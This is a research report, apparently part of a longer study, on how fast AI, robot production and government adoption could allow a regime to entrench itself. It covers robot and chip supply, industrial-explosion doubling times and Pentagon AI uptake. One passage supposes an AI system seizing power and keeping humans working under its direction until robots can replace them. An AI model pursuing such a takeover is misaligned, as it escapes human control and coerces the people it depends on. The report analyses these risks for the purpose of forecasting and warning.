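A shortage of computing power is unlikely to delay automated surveillance and force. The United States has roughly 800,000 police officers, and about 190,000 are on duty at any moment if they work 40-hour weeks. Running a human-level AI system to fill each of those posts would take chips equivalent to about half a million H100s, less than a third of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The government would also need about 190,000 robots that could climb stairs, handle a struggling person and work for most of the day, plus spares.

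By 2025, some drones in the war in Ukraine could steer themselves, but they still depended on people. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that these drones hit their targets about 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for drones that a pilot had to fly all the way. They did better largely because fewer were lost when the enemy jammed their radio links. A person still usually chose the target, and many more people built, moved, armed and repaired the drones.

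Killing someone from the air is easier to automate than arresting them. A regime could have machines that could kill many people well before it had machines that could run a prison or guard a polling station. It could use such weapons to frighten people into staying at home, but it would find it much harder to use them to force people to work.

A ruler could benefit from automation long before machines had replaced everyone. Suppose a regime needs 100,000 reliable people to hold the capital, but only a quarter of its 300,000 soldiers and police would fire on a crowd, which leaves it 25,000 short. If machines can do the work of those 25,000, the regime can hold the capital even though the rest of the force would refuse, provided that they don't fight on the other side. Automated surveillance would also help the regime work out which quarter it could trust.

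How soon surveillance and force could run without people depends on who is trying to automate them. A government with loyal police and enough chips could automate most of its watching and judging within a year or so of AGI, then gradually replace its officers. A small group without an army would need machines that can use force from the start, so its pace would be limited by how fast factories could build them or how fast it could seize control of existing ones.

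## How fast robots, factories and computing capacity could be built

The world's factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. At that rate, they would take twelve years to make 190,000, enough to replace the American police officers on duty at any moment. Today's humanoids couldn't do the job, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. A government that planned to replace its police with robots would have to wait until robots could do the work, and then until factories had built enough of them.

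In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how quickly manufacturers could increase production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as they could get.

### Robot factories and their parts

The last column of the table assumes that demand surges at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Plausible yearly output at the end of 2030 |
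|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million |

Denain and Rivière are wary of extrapolating the recent growth in humanoid robot production, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from half a million to a million. They assume that growth slows somewhat and that factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year when demand surges.

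A large increase in output would require new factories. Builders in China could finish one in 6 to 9 months if cost were not a constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though converting a car plant takes only 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take about 40,000 people and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000, which a large country could supply.

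The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision gears called reducers, which convert a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs six reducers of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids if none are used for anything else. Making reducers doesn't require clean rooms, as making chips does, so suppliers could plausibly raise output 10- to 30-fold within three years of a surge in demand. Shortages of other parts would then limit production. For example, the world currently makes only enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year.

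Denain and Rivière also looked at how fast factories responded to earlier emergencies. American fighter production grew by 25% a year before the Second World War mobilisation and by 180% a year during it. Speed-ups like those in their historical cases would give 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their own estimate is lower, at 5–10 million, because factories and gears take time to produce. They consider 1.5–3 million clearly achievable.

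Some estimates are far higher. *Once robots can do physical jobs*, by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. But robot factories seem to need about as much floor space per humanoid as car factories need per car, and the world makes roughly 90 million cars a year. To reach a billion robots, the converted factories would have to make about ten times as many in the same space, and they would also need a huge supply of gears.

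The cost of humanoid robots is a problem now but probably wouldn't remain one. The Robot Report, a trade publication, says one leading developer puts the cost of a humanoid at several hundred thousand dollars, which few customers can justify. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from a cost of $100,000 and assumes it falls by about 20% with each doubling of production. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million is about ten doublings, which would cut the cost to about $11,000.

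Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots and assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run everything. Robots could do little to speed up construction until there were many of them. Superhuman AI might help much earlier by redesigning robots to use fewer scarce parts. For example, a robot guard on wheels needs no gears for knees or ankles, and better software has already let robots with simple grippers do very precise work. These omissions make the estimates too low if AGI arrives before the surge in demand, as it would in the argument for fast entrenchment.

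### How fast machines could make more machines

An economy in which robots did all the work could grow much faster than today's. Today, a second steel mill is useless without people to staff it. If factories could make robot workers too, each round of production could be used to make the next round larger.

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast robots, factories and computing capacity could be built in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The estimate uses input-output tables, which are US government records of what each industry buys from every other.

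A toy economy with two industries shows the method. Each mining machine produces 20 tonnes of metal a year. Each building machine turns 20 tonnes of metal a year into two new machines, of either kind. Machines never wear out, and new ones start work the following year.

If a fraction *m* of the machines are mining machines, there is enough metal for 2*m* new machines per existing machine, and enough building capacity for 2(1 − *m*). The smaller number sets the limit:

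new machines per existing machine = min(2*m*, 2(1 − *m*))

The economy grows fastest when *m*, the share of machines that mine metal, is one half. A hundred machines then make a hundred more in a year, so the economy doubles every year. If only a tenth of the machines mine metal, the metal runs out after 20 new machines, and the economy grows by 20% that year.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth rate for any number of industries. As *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains, it is the highest rate at which the output of every good can keep pace with the amount that a growing economy uses up. For the real economy, the calculation finds the largest growth rate *g* that satisfies

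*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

for some mix of industries *x*. Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output and *A* gives the materials and services it uses per dollar of output. *D* covers the replacement of worn-out equipment, and *K* is the stock of equipment and buildings it needs.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a longer series on the same research, solves this for about 400 industries using 2017 data. The table assumes that plants run day and night, as in a wartime emergency, and adds one complication at a time.

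| What the model includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months |

Robots are a small part of the cost of growth, since most of the investment goes into buildings, machinery, metals and similar goods. If robots and the computing power behind them both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row rises only to about 18 months.

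These figures assume no new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets the automated economy choose different methods from those already known, and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. Mines and factories without people wouldn't need offices or driver's cabs. Cheap robot labour would also make some old methods attractive again. For example, a 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne of steel.

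Construction delays set a limit on how far such savings can go. If the economy would grow at rate *a* without delays, and new equipment takes *L* years to start work, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

Waiting for buildings slows growth by a larger percentage in a faster-growing economy. A three-month delay cuts a growth rate of 0.8 a year to 0.68, a loss of 15%, and a rate of 2.0 to 1.4, a loss of 30%.

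### Why the first doubling would take several years

Yearly doubling assumes an economy that is already automated and has the right mix of industries. The present economy meets neither condition, so its first doubling would take longer. Suppose it has 100 machines that make consumer goods and only two that can copy themselves. If the two double every year, they take a little over five and a half years to reach 100, at which point the whole economy has doubled. The next doubling takes just over a year and a half.

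The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition for 71 industries, with people's consumption held at its present level. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity would take the longest of the important industries to double, because it is already large and power stations are expensive. Binder treats electricity as the best single measure of the economy's size.

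If half of output were invested and new equipment took six months to start work, electricity production would double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3. With a one-year delay and only 30% of output invested, the first doubling would take nearly seven years. In the version where plants run day and night, the robot population would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach the hundreds of millions by the eighth.

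Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, says that Binder's analysis shows such growth is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because the model assumes a planner who redirects investment towards growth from the first day, and real investors and ministries would take longer to be convinced. But knowing that such growth is possible is more useful for assessing lock-in than for ordinary economic forecasting, because a government intent on permanent power might act much like the planner.

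### From AI-directed workers to machines that double in days

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, describes an industrial explosion that starts before capable robots exist. In its first stage, AI directs human workers. A builder might wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI system watches every movement, gives advice and coordinates the job with hundreds of others.

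Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive. The number of manual workers could also double if people who had lost office jobs took manual ones. Multiplying these gives a gain of about ten times, which seems too high for the near term.

Better-directed workers would still share the same furnaces, cranes and power stations. In Binder's model, running every plant day and night raises the economy's maximum growth rate by only about 40%. Even a twofold gain would help a government build its first robot factories, but the government would still depend on the workers. It could also use the cameras and earpieces to monitor them.

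In the second stage, robots replace the workers and start building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would then double in about a year. One of their methods starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half the worth of its physical capital. If all of that value were new capital, the stock would double in two years, and better management by AI might shorten this to between six months and a year.

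The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from the bottom up. Small organisms tend to reproduce faster than large ones. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. Davidson and Hadshar treat a doubling time of days or weeks as a limit on how fast machines could eventually multiply.

Doubling times of under a week would come too late to matter for most of what a government needs. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, which is within the paper's range. After about six years, the number of machines would have grown 260,000-fold and would start doubling in under a week. If there were 10 million robots at the start, there would by then be more than 300 for every person on Earth.

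These estimates look inconsistent mainly because they start from different moments.

| Estimate | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, first stage | AI can direct human workers | One-off gain of perhaps ten times |
| Denain and Rivière | Demand for capable robots surges, and people still run the factories | 5–10 million humanoids a year after three years |
| Binder, transition | AI and robots can do all the work, but few automated factories exist | Electricity doubles in about four years, then in about two |
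| Binder, maximum growth | The automated economy has the right mix of industries | Output doubles about once a year |
| Davidson and Hadshar, second stage | Robots can do all physical work | Robots double about once a year |
| Davidson and Hadshar, third stage | Technology nears its physical limits | Machines double in days or weeks |

Most of them also assume that AI can control a robot well enough to do ordinary manual work. Binder expects AGI to have that ability, and points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so the hardware has long been good enough. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to learn manual work later than office work, partly because there is much less data to learn from. If they are right, AI could do all of a company's office work for some time before anyone could mass-produce useful robots.

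### A machine for every soldier and police officer

The world has very roughly 50 million soldiers and police officers. A robot that worked around the clock could do the work of about four people with 40-hour weeks, so replacing all the soldiers and police would take about 12 million robots, plus spares. A ruler who wanted one robot for each soldier and officer replaced would need 50 million.

The table counts years from the surge in demand. Its first two rows assume output grows steadily from 200,000 humanoids a year to Denain and Rivière's 5–10 million after three years.

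| How production grows | 12 million machines | 50 million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Output then stays at 5–10 million a year | 3½–4½ years | 7–12 years |
| Output then doubles every year | 3½–4 years | 5–6 years |
| The number of robots starts at 200,000 and doubles every year | 6 years | 8 years |

Yearly doubling is slower at the start than Denain and Rivière's path, because ordinary factories with human staff can make robots faster than a small number of robots can copy themselves. Self-copying matters more once there are millions of robots. But even if output doubled every six months after the third year, reaching 50 million would take between four and five years.

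No government would get all of these robots, since factories, farms and hospitals would want them too. But a government that bought a tenth of the world's humanoids would have enough to replace the American police about two years after demand surged, even without an industrial explosion. The world as a whole would take much longer to be able to replace its soldiers.

Drones would be even faster to build than humanoids. Factories could make 50 million in about three years at the 2025 rate, or in three to six months at the rate Denain and Rivière think is achievable by the end of 2030. Most drones made today aren't weapons, but a ruler who only wanted to frighten people off the streets might be able to do it with drones, without waiting for humanoids.

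### Chips, memory and electricity

A robot also needs computing power to control it. If controlling one robot at human level takes two or three H100 chips, 12 million robots would need the equivalent of about 32 million H100s, or four-fifths of the AI computing capacity likely to be running at the end of 2026. Binder assumes each robot needs about a tenth as much computing power. If chip sales kept growing at their recent pace, there would be plenty of chips by the time factories had made 12 million robots.

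That pace might not last. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that doubling the production of the most advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle, because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder replies that chips are too small a share of the economy's capital to hold it back for long, but admits not having investigated this in detail. The reply is more convincing for the long run than for the first few years, because spending more doesn't immediately produce more of the machines that make advanced chips.

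The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory, chip packaging, transformers, gas turbines and grid connections among the current bottlenecks for data centres. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, buyers wait one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. Manufacturers are wary of building many new factories in case demand falls.

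The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, still forecasts rapid growth, with data centres using about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). They used 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World, which implies growth of about 16% a year. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the expansion involves $4 trillion of spending and includes 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Morales describes power grids, rather than chips, as the bottleneck.

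Total electricity demand is growing much more slowly. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that demand will grow 3.6% in 2026. At that rate, it would take about 20 years to double. Doubling in four years, as in Binder's transition, would require growth of 19% a year.

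Binder argues that the waits for turbines and transformers are long because many customers are queuing, not because the equipment takes long to make. Robots could therefore shorten the waits by building more turbine factories. But those factories would themselves take time and equipment to build, so for the first two or three years after AGI, most of the world's electricity would have to come from power stations that already exist or are under construction.

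Electricity is a serious obstacle to doubling the whole economy, but a much smaller one to automating a police force. Robots use about 1 kilowatt each, so 12 million would need 12 gigawatts, and the chips to control them might need another 48. The total is about 2% of the world's electricity. A state could get its share of this power by rationing other users, or by taking over data centres that already have a grid connection.

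Data centres now cost more than technology companies can pay for from their own balance sheets, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The pace of building therefore also depends on what outside investors expect to earn. If those investors lost confidence and construction stopped a few years before AGI, whoever wanted to use AGI for enforcement would start with fewer chips.

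### Work that machines can't do

Many economists doubt that automation could make the economy grow so fast. In a model by Jones and Tonetti, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. The tasks that people still have to do are weak links that limit output. An automated steel industry could make a thousand times as much steel, but if people had to inspect every beam, most of the steel could not be shipped.

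Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If humans were needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That assumes people could learn the remaining jobs, though surgeons and specialist toolmakers take years to train. But a government would need far less than 20-fold growth to replace its army.

Weak links also leave people with some power. If human technicians still had to repair the machines that cut robots' gears, a few thousand of them could stop production by refusing to work. The government could pay them well, threaten them or stockpile parts, but it couldn't ignore them. An economy that is 95% automated might grow almost as fast as a fully automated one and still need human workers.

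The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) makes a different objection, that production has to serve consumers in the end, and people can only consume so much. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, they would end up with the equivalent of empty apartment blocks. This may be a good reason to doubt forecasts of 30% annual GDP growth. It has less force against Binder's estimates, which count physical output, and very little if a government wants robots for its own use, because it can buy them without consumer demand, as governments already do with tanks.

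### Raw materials and regulation

Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. Copper is among the harder materials to supply. If the economy grew fivefold, miners would have to use ore about half as rich as today's, and Binder estimates that they would need about twice as much equipment per tonne of metal. Manufacturers could often use aluminium instead.

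Oil would run short sooner, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to between one and a half and two years.

A government may be unable to get a material even if the world has enough of it. Powerful electric motors often use magnets containing dysprosium, which comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. China also has dense clusters of companies that make robots and their parts. A government elsewhere might have to find substitutes or build its own supply chain, which could add years at the start, when delay would matter most.

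Regulation could also slow the build-out. Binder thinks regulation is unlikely to stop it, because the profits would be enormous and the work could move to any state or country that allowed it. Even if the build-out went ahead somewhere, a ban could still delay it for many years in a particular country.

Regulation would be less of an obstacle to a government trying to entrench itself, since it writes the rules. If it could cancel planning inquiries and seize land, it might build as fast as China does, even in a country where factories now take two years. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage for this kind of reason, even if they were behind in AI. An elected government would first have to get past its courts and legislature, and large building sites are hard to hide from either.

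### Which forms of entrenchment need the machines

A ruler with loyal soldiers and police would need to build very little of this, since software could do much of the watching and judging while people made the arrests. Major powers that bound their existing armies to a treaty wouldn't have to wait for new factories either.

A ruler who can't rely on all of the army needs more machines, but perhaps not many. The regime that was 25,000 people short of holding its capital could fill the gap with about six weeks of world humanoid production, at 200,000 a year. Replacing a whole national police force would take a couple of years after capable robots went into mass production, or less if the government seized robots that companies had already bought.

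A government would find it much harder to do without its population's labour. About 25 million Americans work in farming, mining, construction, manufacturing and utilities, and replacing them would take around 6 million robots working day and night. That is nearly all the robots the world would make in the first three years of Denain and Rivière's surge. Until those workers are replaced, a general strike could still leave the government without food or electricity. Afterwards, in Binder's comparison, any state could be like a petrostate, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because their money comes from oil instead of taxes.

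A government that had to defeat foreign rivals by outproducing them would depend most on the industrial explosion. The first doubling of its economy would take several years, and its rivals would be building during that time too.

An AI system that took power for itself would face the same shortage of machines. If it got rid of people too early, nobody would be left to repair the power stations that kept it running. It might therefore keep people working under its direction, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, until it had enough robots to replace them.

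## How fast governments and firms would adopt the new systems

A government could have trustworthy guardians and enough chips and robots, and still rely on people for years because its ministries hadn't changed how they work. The fifth premise of the argument for fast entrenchment is that this delay would be short. Most earlier technologies took decades to spread after they first worked.

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about another twenty years to reach half. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rebuilt their factories around the flow of work.

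American firms began buying computers in the 1950s, but national productivity growth didn't pick up until about 1995. An IMF (2025) article cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that the last stage is the slowest. Factories took forty years to adopt electric power, and some were using electric motors by the 1890s, so reorganisation took about thirty of those years.

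### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities keep improving quickly. Organisations doing high-stakes work have to satisfy safety rules, decide who is liable for mistakes and retrain their staff. They also have good reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor cite, among other examples, a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital.

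Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these obstacles lie outside the AI, so self-improvement wouldn't overcome them, contrary to what some critics think. A better model doesn't change the regulations on medical devices, for example. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

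They also argue that user counts exaggerate how far AI has spread. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

But use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Users hadn't learned anything new, so part of what looked like people being slow to change their habits was a product flaw that a company could fix with an update.

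Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI can improve itself. That concession matters more because METR found in 2026 that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

### The case for speed

Binder thinks AGI would spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. A firm can hire an accountant without rebuilding its offices. By definition, AGI could do every task as well as a person, including learning a ministry's odd procedures, writing software to connect itself to old databases and training its human colleagues. Unlike an electric motor, it could also redesign the workplace where it is used. Most officials could use it through the phones and computers they already have.

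If that is right, today's adoption figures are weak evidence about AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes this as a central reply to the historical comparisons. *ai is not normal technology* (2026), a post on LessWrong, adds that a slow start doesn't show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

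The comparison with skilled workers has limits. Suppose a ministry takes ten weeks to issue a building permit, with two weeks spent on the work and eight waiting for signatures. AI that did the work instantly would still leave an eight-week wait. However capable the AI, the ministry could shorten that wait only by requiring fewer signatures or giving AI the authority to sign.

Because this report counts time from the arrival of AGI, a five-year delay in adoption would be a large part of the answer. Binder calls a few years of diffusion a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, which is reasonable for a forecast of when the economy will be automated.

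### How far AI had spread by 2026

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to adopt them. If *s* is the share of people or firms that have adopted, the simplest curve of this kind assumes that

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

rises by the same amount *k* each year. Going from 10% to 90% then takes ln 81 / *k*, or about 4.4 / *k* years. The table applies this to several cases.

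| What is measured | Change | Time from 10% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of power in US factories | 5% in 1899 to 50% in about 1919 | 30 years |
| EU firms using AI | 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2025 | 16 years |
| Firms in OECD countries using AI | 9% in 2023 to 20% in 2025 | 9 years |
| US employees using AI at work | 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025 | 9 years |
| Pentagon staff who have used generative AI | 3% in 2025 to 57% in September 2026 | 1–2 years |

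The figures for firms match the growth rates of 27% and 52% a year in *The Agentic Economy* (2026). The figures for employees come from the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), and the Pentagon's figures come from Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026).

The table makes AI adoption look faster than it is, because the row on motors measures how much of the work they did, while the other rows count anyone who used AI at all. In his 2025 talk *AI as Normal Technology*, named after the essay, Narayanan reported that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

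Consumer agents raise the same problem. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, about one in 40, set up Meta's Muse agent in about six weeks. That is very fast adoption for a product that can act for its user. But the total doesn't distinguish someone who lets an agent book a restaurant from someone who lets it run a business.

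On all the counts below, the Pentagon went from almost no use of its AI platform to widespread use in less than two years, though its own figures conflict. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million in June as daily users. In September, a senior official told a conference that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure.

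AI companies have gone furthest in handing real work to AI systems. At Anthropic, for example, Claude does a growing share of the research. These companies have staff who are unusually willing to adopt AI and few outside rules on how they do research, so they show how fast an organisation can change when it faces few obstacles.

### From using AI to obeying it

An official who asks AI to draft a letter still decides whether to send it. AI has more authority if it recommends whom to arrest, still more if it issues the warrant unless someone objects, and the most if nobody can overrule it. Lock-in requires this last level of authority, at least in the functions that keep a government in power.

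In 2026 the Pentagon was mostly at an early stage of adoption. Its staff had made 100,000 agents to help with their jobs, and some officials were using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). In June the Pentagon launched a programme to develop agents for battle management and targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*).

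Authority can also shift from officials to AI without any change in the rules, as it reportedly did with Israel's Lavender system. An official who reviews 10 cases in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each. If AI prepares the cases and the office raises the quota to 500 a day, the official has less than a minute for each.

### A few functions are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about the whole economy. A government that wants to entrench itself needs AI in the security services, communications, payments and the parts of the administration that carry out its orders, but not in every hospital and law firm.

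These functions employ relatively few people. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, and troops and police together make up about one in 80 US workers. Three companies run most of the country's mobile networks, and a small number of banks and card companies handle most payments.

A government can also remove many of the obstacles that slow adoption in hospitals. Safety rules and liability exist largely to protect people from others' mistakes, and a ruler may care little about mistakes that harm opponents. The ruler could exempt the secret police from lawsuits by decree. Mistakes that hurt supporters, such as a system freezing the army's pay, would be harder to ignore.

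Military procurement has often been slow in normal times. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, in 2017. By September 2026, nine years later, more than 100,000 people were using the resulting system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands the following month (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The military has also begun to reorganise around the system, and its AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

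Later changes can go much faster because the basic system is already in place. The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, then added ChatGPT and Grok in August. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT first had to pass months of security testing and was approved only for unclassified work. The department also plans to put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks.

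If AGI arrived after that, the Pentagon might be able to adopt it by changing the model behind a screen its staff already used. Much of the delay we would expect from history would have passed before AGI existed. The department is also working on the remaining obstacles. It has a task force that redesigns how units such as the 82nd Airborne Division work (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*), and the army is testing an AI tool to speed up procurement (Jamison, 2026, *Army Pilots AI-Assisted Army MAX Platform to Accelerate Service Acquisitions*).

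Computing power may be a harder limit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that the department didn't have enough capacity to put AI into everything. A government could still equip its police and army first.

### Emergencies, decrees and courts

Governments adopt new systems much faster in an emergency. In February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law so that the state could store its data in foreign data centres. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, then moved its systems abroad in less than 45 days, according to Amazon. This involved ordinary cloud computing, but it shows how quickly a country can move its payments and records when it would otherwise lose them.

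The war in Ukraine shows that armed forces can use a new technology before they reorganise around it. Ukrainian soldiers flew small commercial drones from the first weeks of the invasion, but President Zelensky didn't order a separate branch of the armed forces for drones until February 2024. That two-year delay was still far shorter than the thirty years factories took to reorganise around electric motors.

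Even medicine can change quickly. After the US government relaxed its rules during the Covid-19 pandemic, remote visits by Medicare patients rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to almost 53 million in 2020. Patients already had phones, and doctors already knew how to use them, so the rules had caused much of the delay.

A centralised state can go further by giving a new system authority at once. In February 2020 the Chinese city of Hangzhou introduced a phone app to control the spread of Covid-19. It gave people a coloured code that determined whether they could travel or enter public places. About 200 cities had adopted it within weeks. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou used the system to control protesters, turning the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red during protests over frozen deposits.

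But quick adoption didn't make the system permanent. The authorities punished five officials over the red codes, and the government largely abandoned the codes in December 2022, soon after large protests against its Covid policies. People still had to enforce the codes, and the government had to worry about what the public would do.

In a constitutional state, courts and legislatures can slow adoption, though not always in time. In January 2025, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency gained access to the US Treasury's payment system less than two weeks after President Trump took office. About a week later, a federal judge temporarily barred the team from it. In June, in a separate case, the Supreme Court let the team see Social Security records. A court can act within days if someone notices and sues, but replacing the AI model inside an existing system is much harder to notice than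 the arrival of a new team.

These cases suggest that a centralised state with the necessary chips could put AGI to work in its essential offices within months. A constitutional state might take one to several years in normal times, and much less in a war. These estimates cover only how soon AI could do the work. Replacing the people who use force would also have to wait for robots, and a cautious ruler might want more proof of the systems' loyalty before giving up the power to intervene.

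### Dependence that nobody planned

A state could also become dependent on AI without anyone deciding it should. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people partly because of elections and partly because they need people's taxes, work and obedience. Each time AI replaces an official, soldier or taxpayer, the government needs people a little less. Elections may continue while politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones.

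Each step in adopting AI could be sensible on its own. AI might be cheaper than officials, less corrupt and better at following instructions. A government that refused to use it might fall behind its rivals. Graham reports that when the Pentagon's top AI officer was asked about calls for a slowdown in AI development, he replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

Kulveit and colleagues also expect organisations to stop training people for work that AI will soon do. If a ministry stopped hiring and a tenth of its officials left each year, half would be gone in less than seven years without anyone being dismissed. The ministry might then have too few people who could do the job without AI. Oversight could weaken in the same way. If AI wrote the Pentagon's reports and congressional staff used AI to summarise them, both could follow the rules without any person having examined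 the facts.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. But if AI badly disrupted jobs and public services, the economy might no longer be able to pay for new data centres, or voters might demand a halt while they still had the power to get one.

A country can depend on AI without locking in anyone's values. Suppose its courts, police and payments all run on AI, but three competing companies supply it and parliament can change its instructions. The country couldn't function without AI, but it could still change course. However, most of the system would already be in place for anyone who later gained control of the instructions. With the right passwords and a few loyal engineers, they might be able to carry out a takeover that would otherwise need years of preparation.

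Unplanned adoption is slower than adoption by decree, but it can start long before AGI and meets less resistance. It could also make lock-in unavoidable sooner, without anyone noticing.

### Signs that adoption is no longer the slow step

Sarma and colleagues think the dispute over diffusion may be hard to settle gradually, since both views are consistent with fast uptake and small economic effects. National productivity figures would be a particularly poor warning of lock-in, because a government could automate its police and payments long before the rest of the economy changed. Tracking automation in those functions directly would be more useful.

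| Step | Position in 2026 | Evidence that the delay had nearly gone |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a new model | The Pentagon tested ChatGPT for months | Agencies adopt new models within days, including for secret work |
| Using it | About 500,000 Pentagon staff use AI almost every day | AI does most of the work in an agency, measured in hours |
| Giving it authority | AI mostly drafts, analyses and recommends | AI orders arrests or blocks payments, and people rarely have time to object |
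| Reorganising | Maven has replaced up to ten older systems | Agencies abolish the posts of people who could do the work by hand |

The last two rows matter most. If the police still used AGI mainly to write reports two years after it became available, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look much stronger, even if every officer used it daily. If officials could go back to doing the work themselves within a day or two of an accidental outage, they could still take it back from the AI. If the outage stopped the police and payment systems, adoption would already have gone far enough to be hard to reverse.

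## Whether one country could outgrow all its rivals

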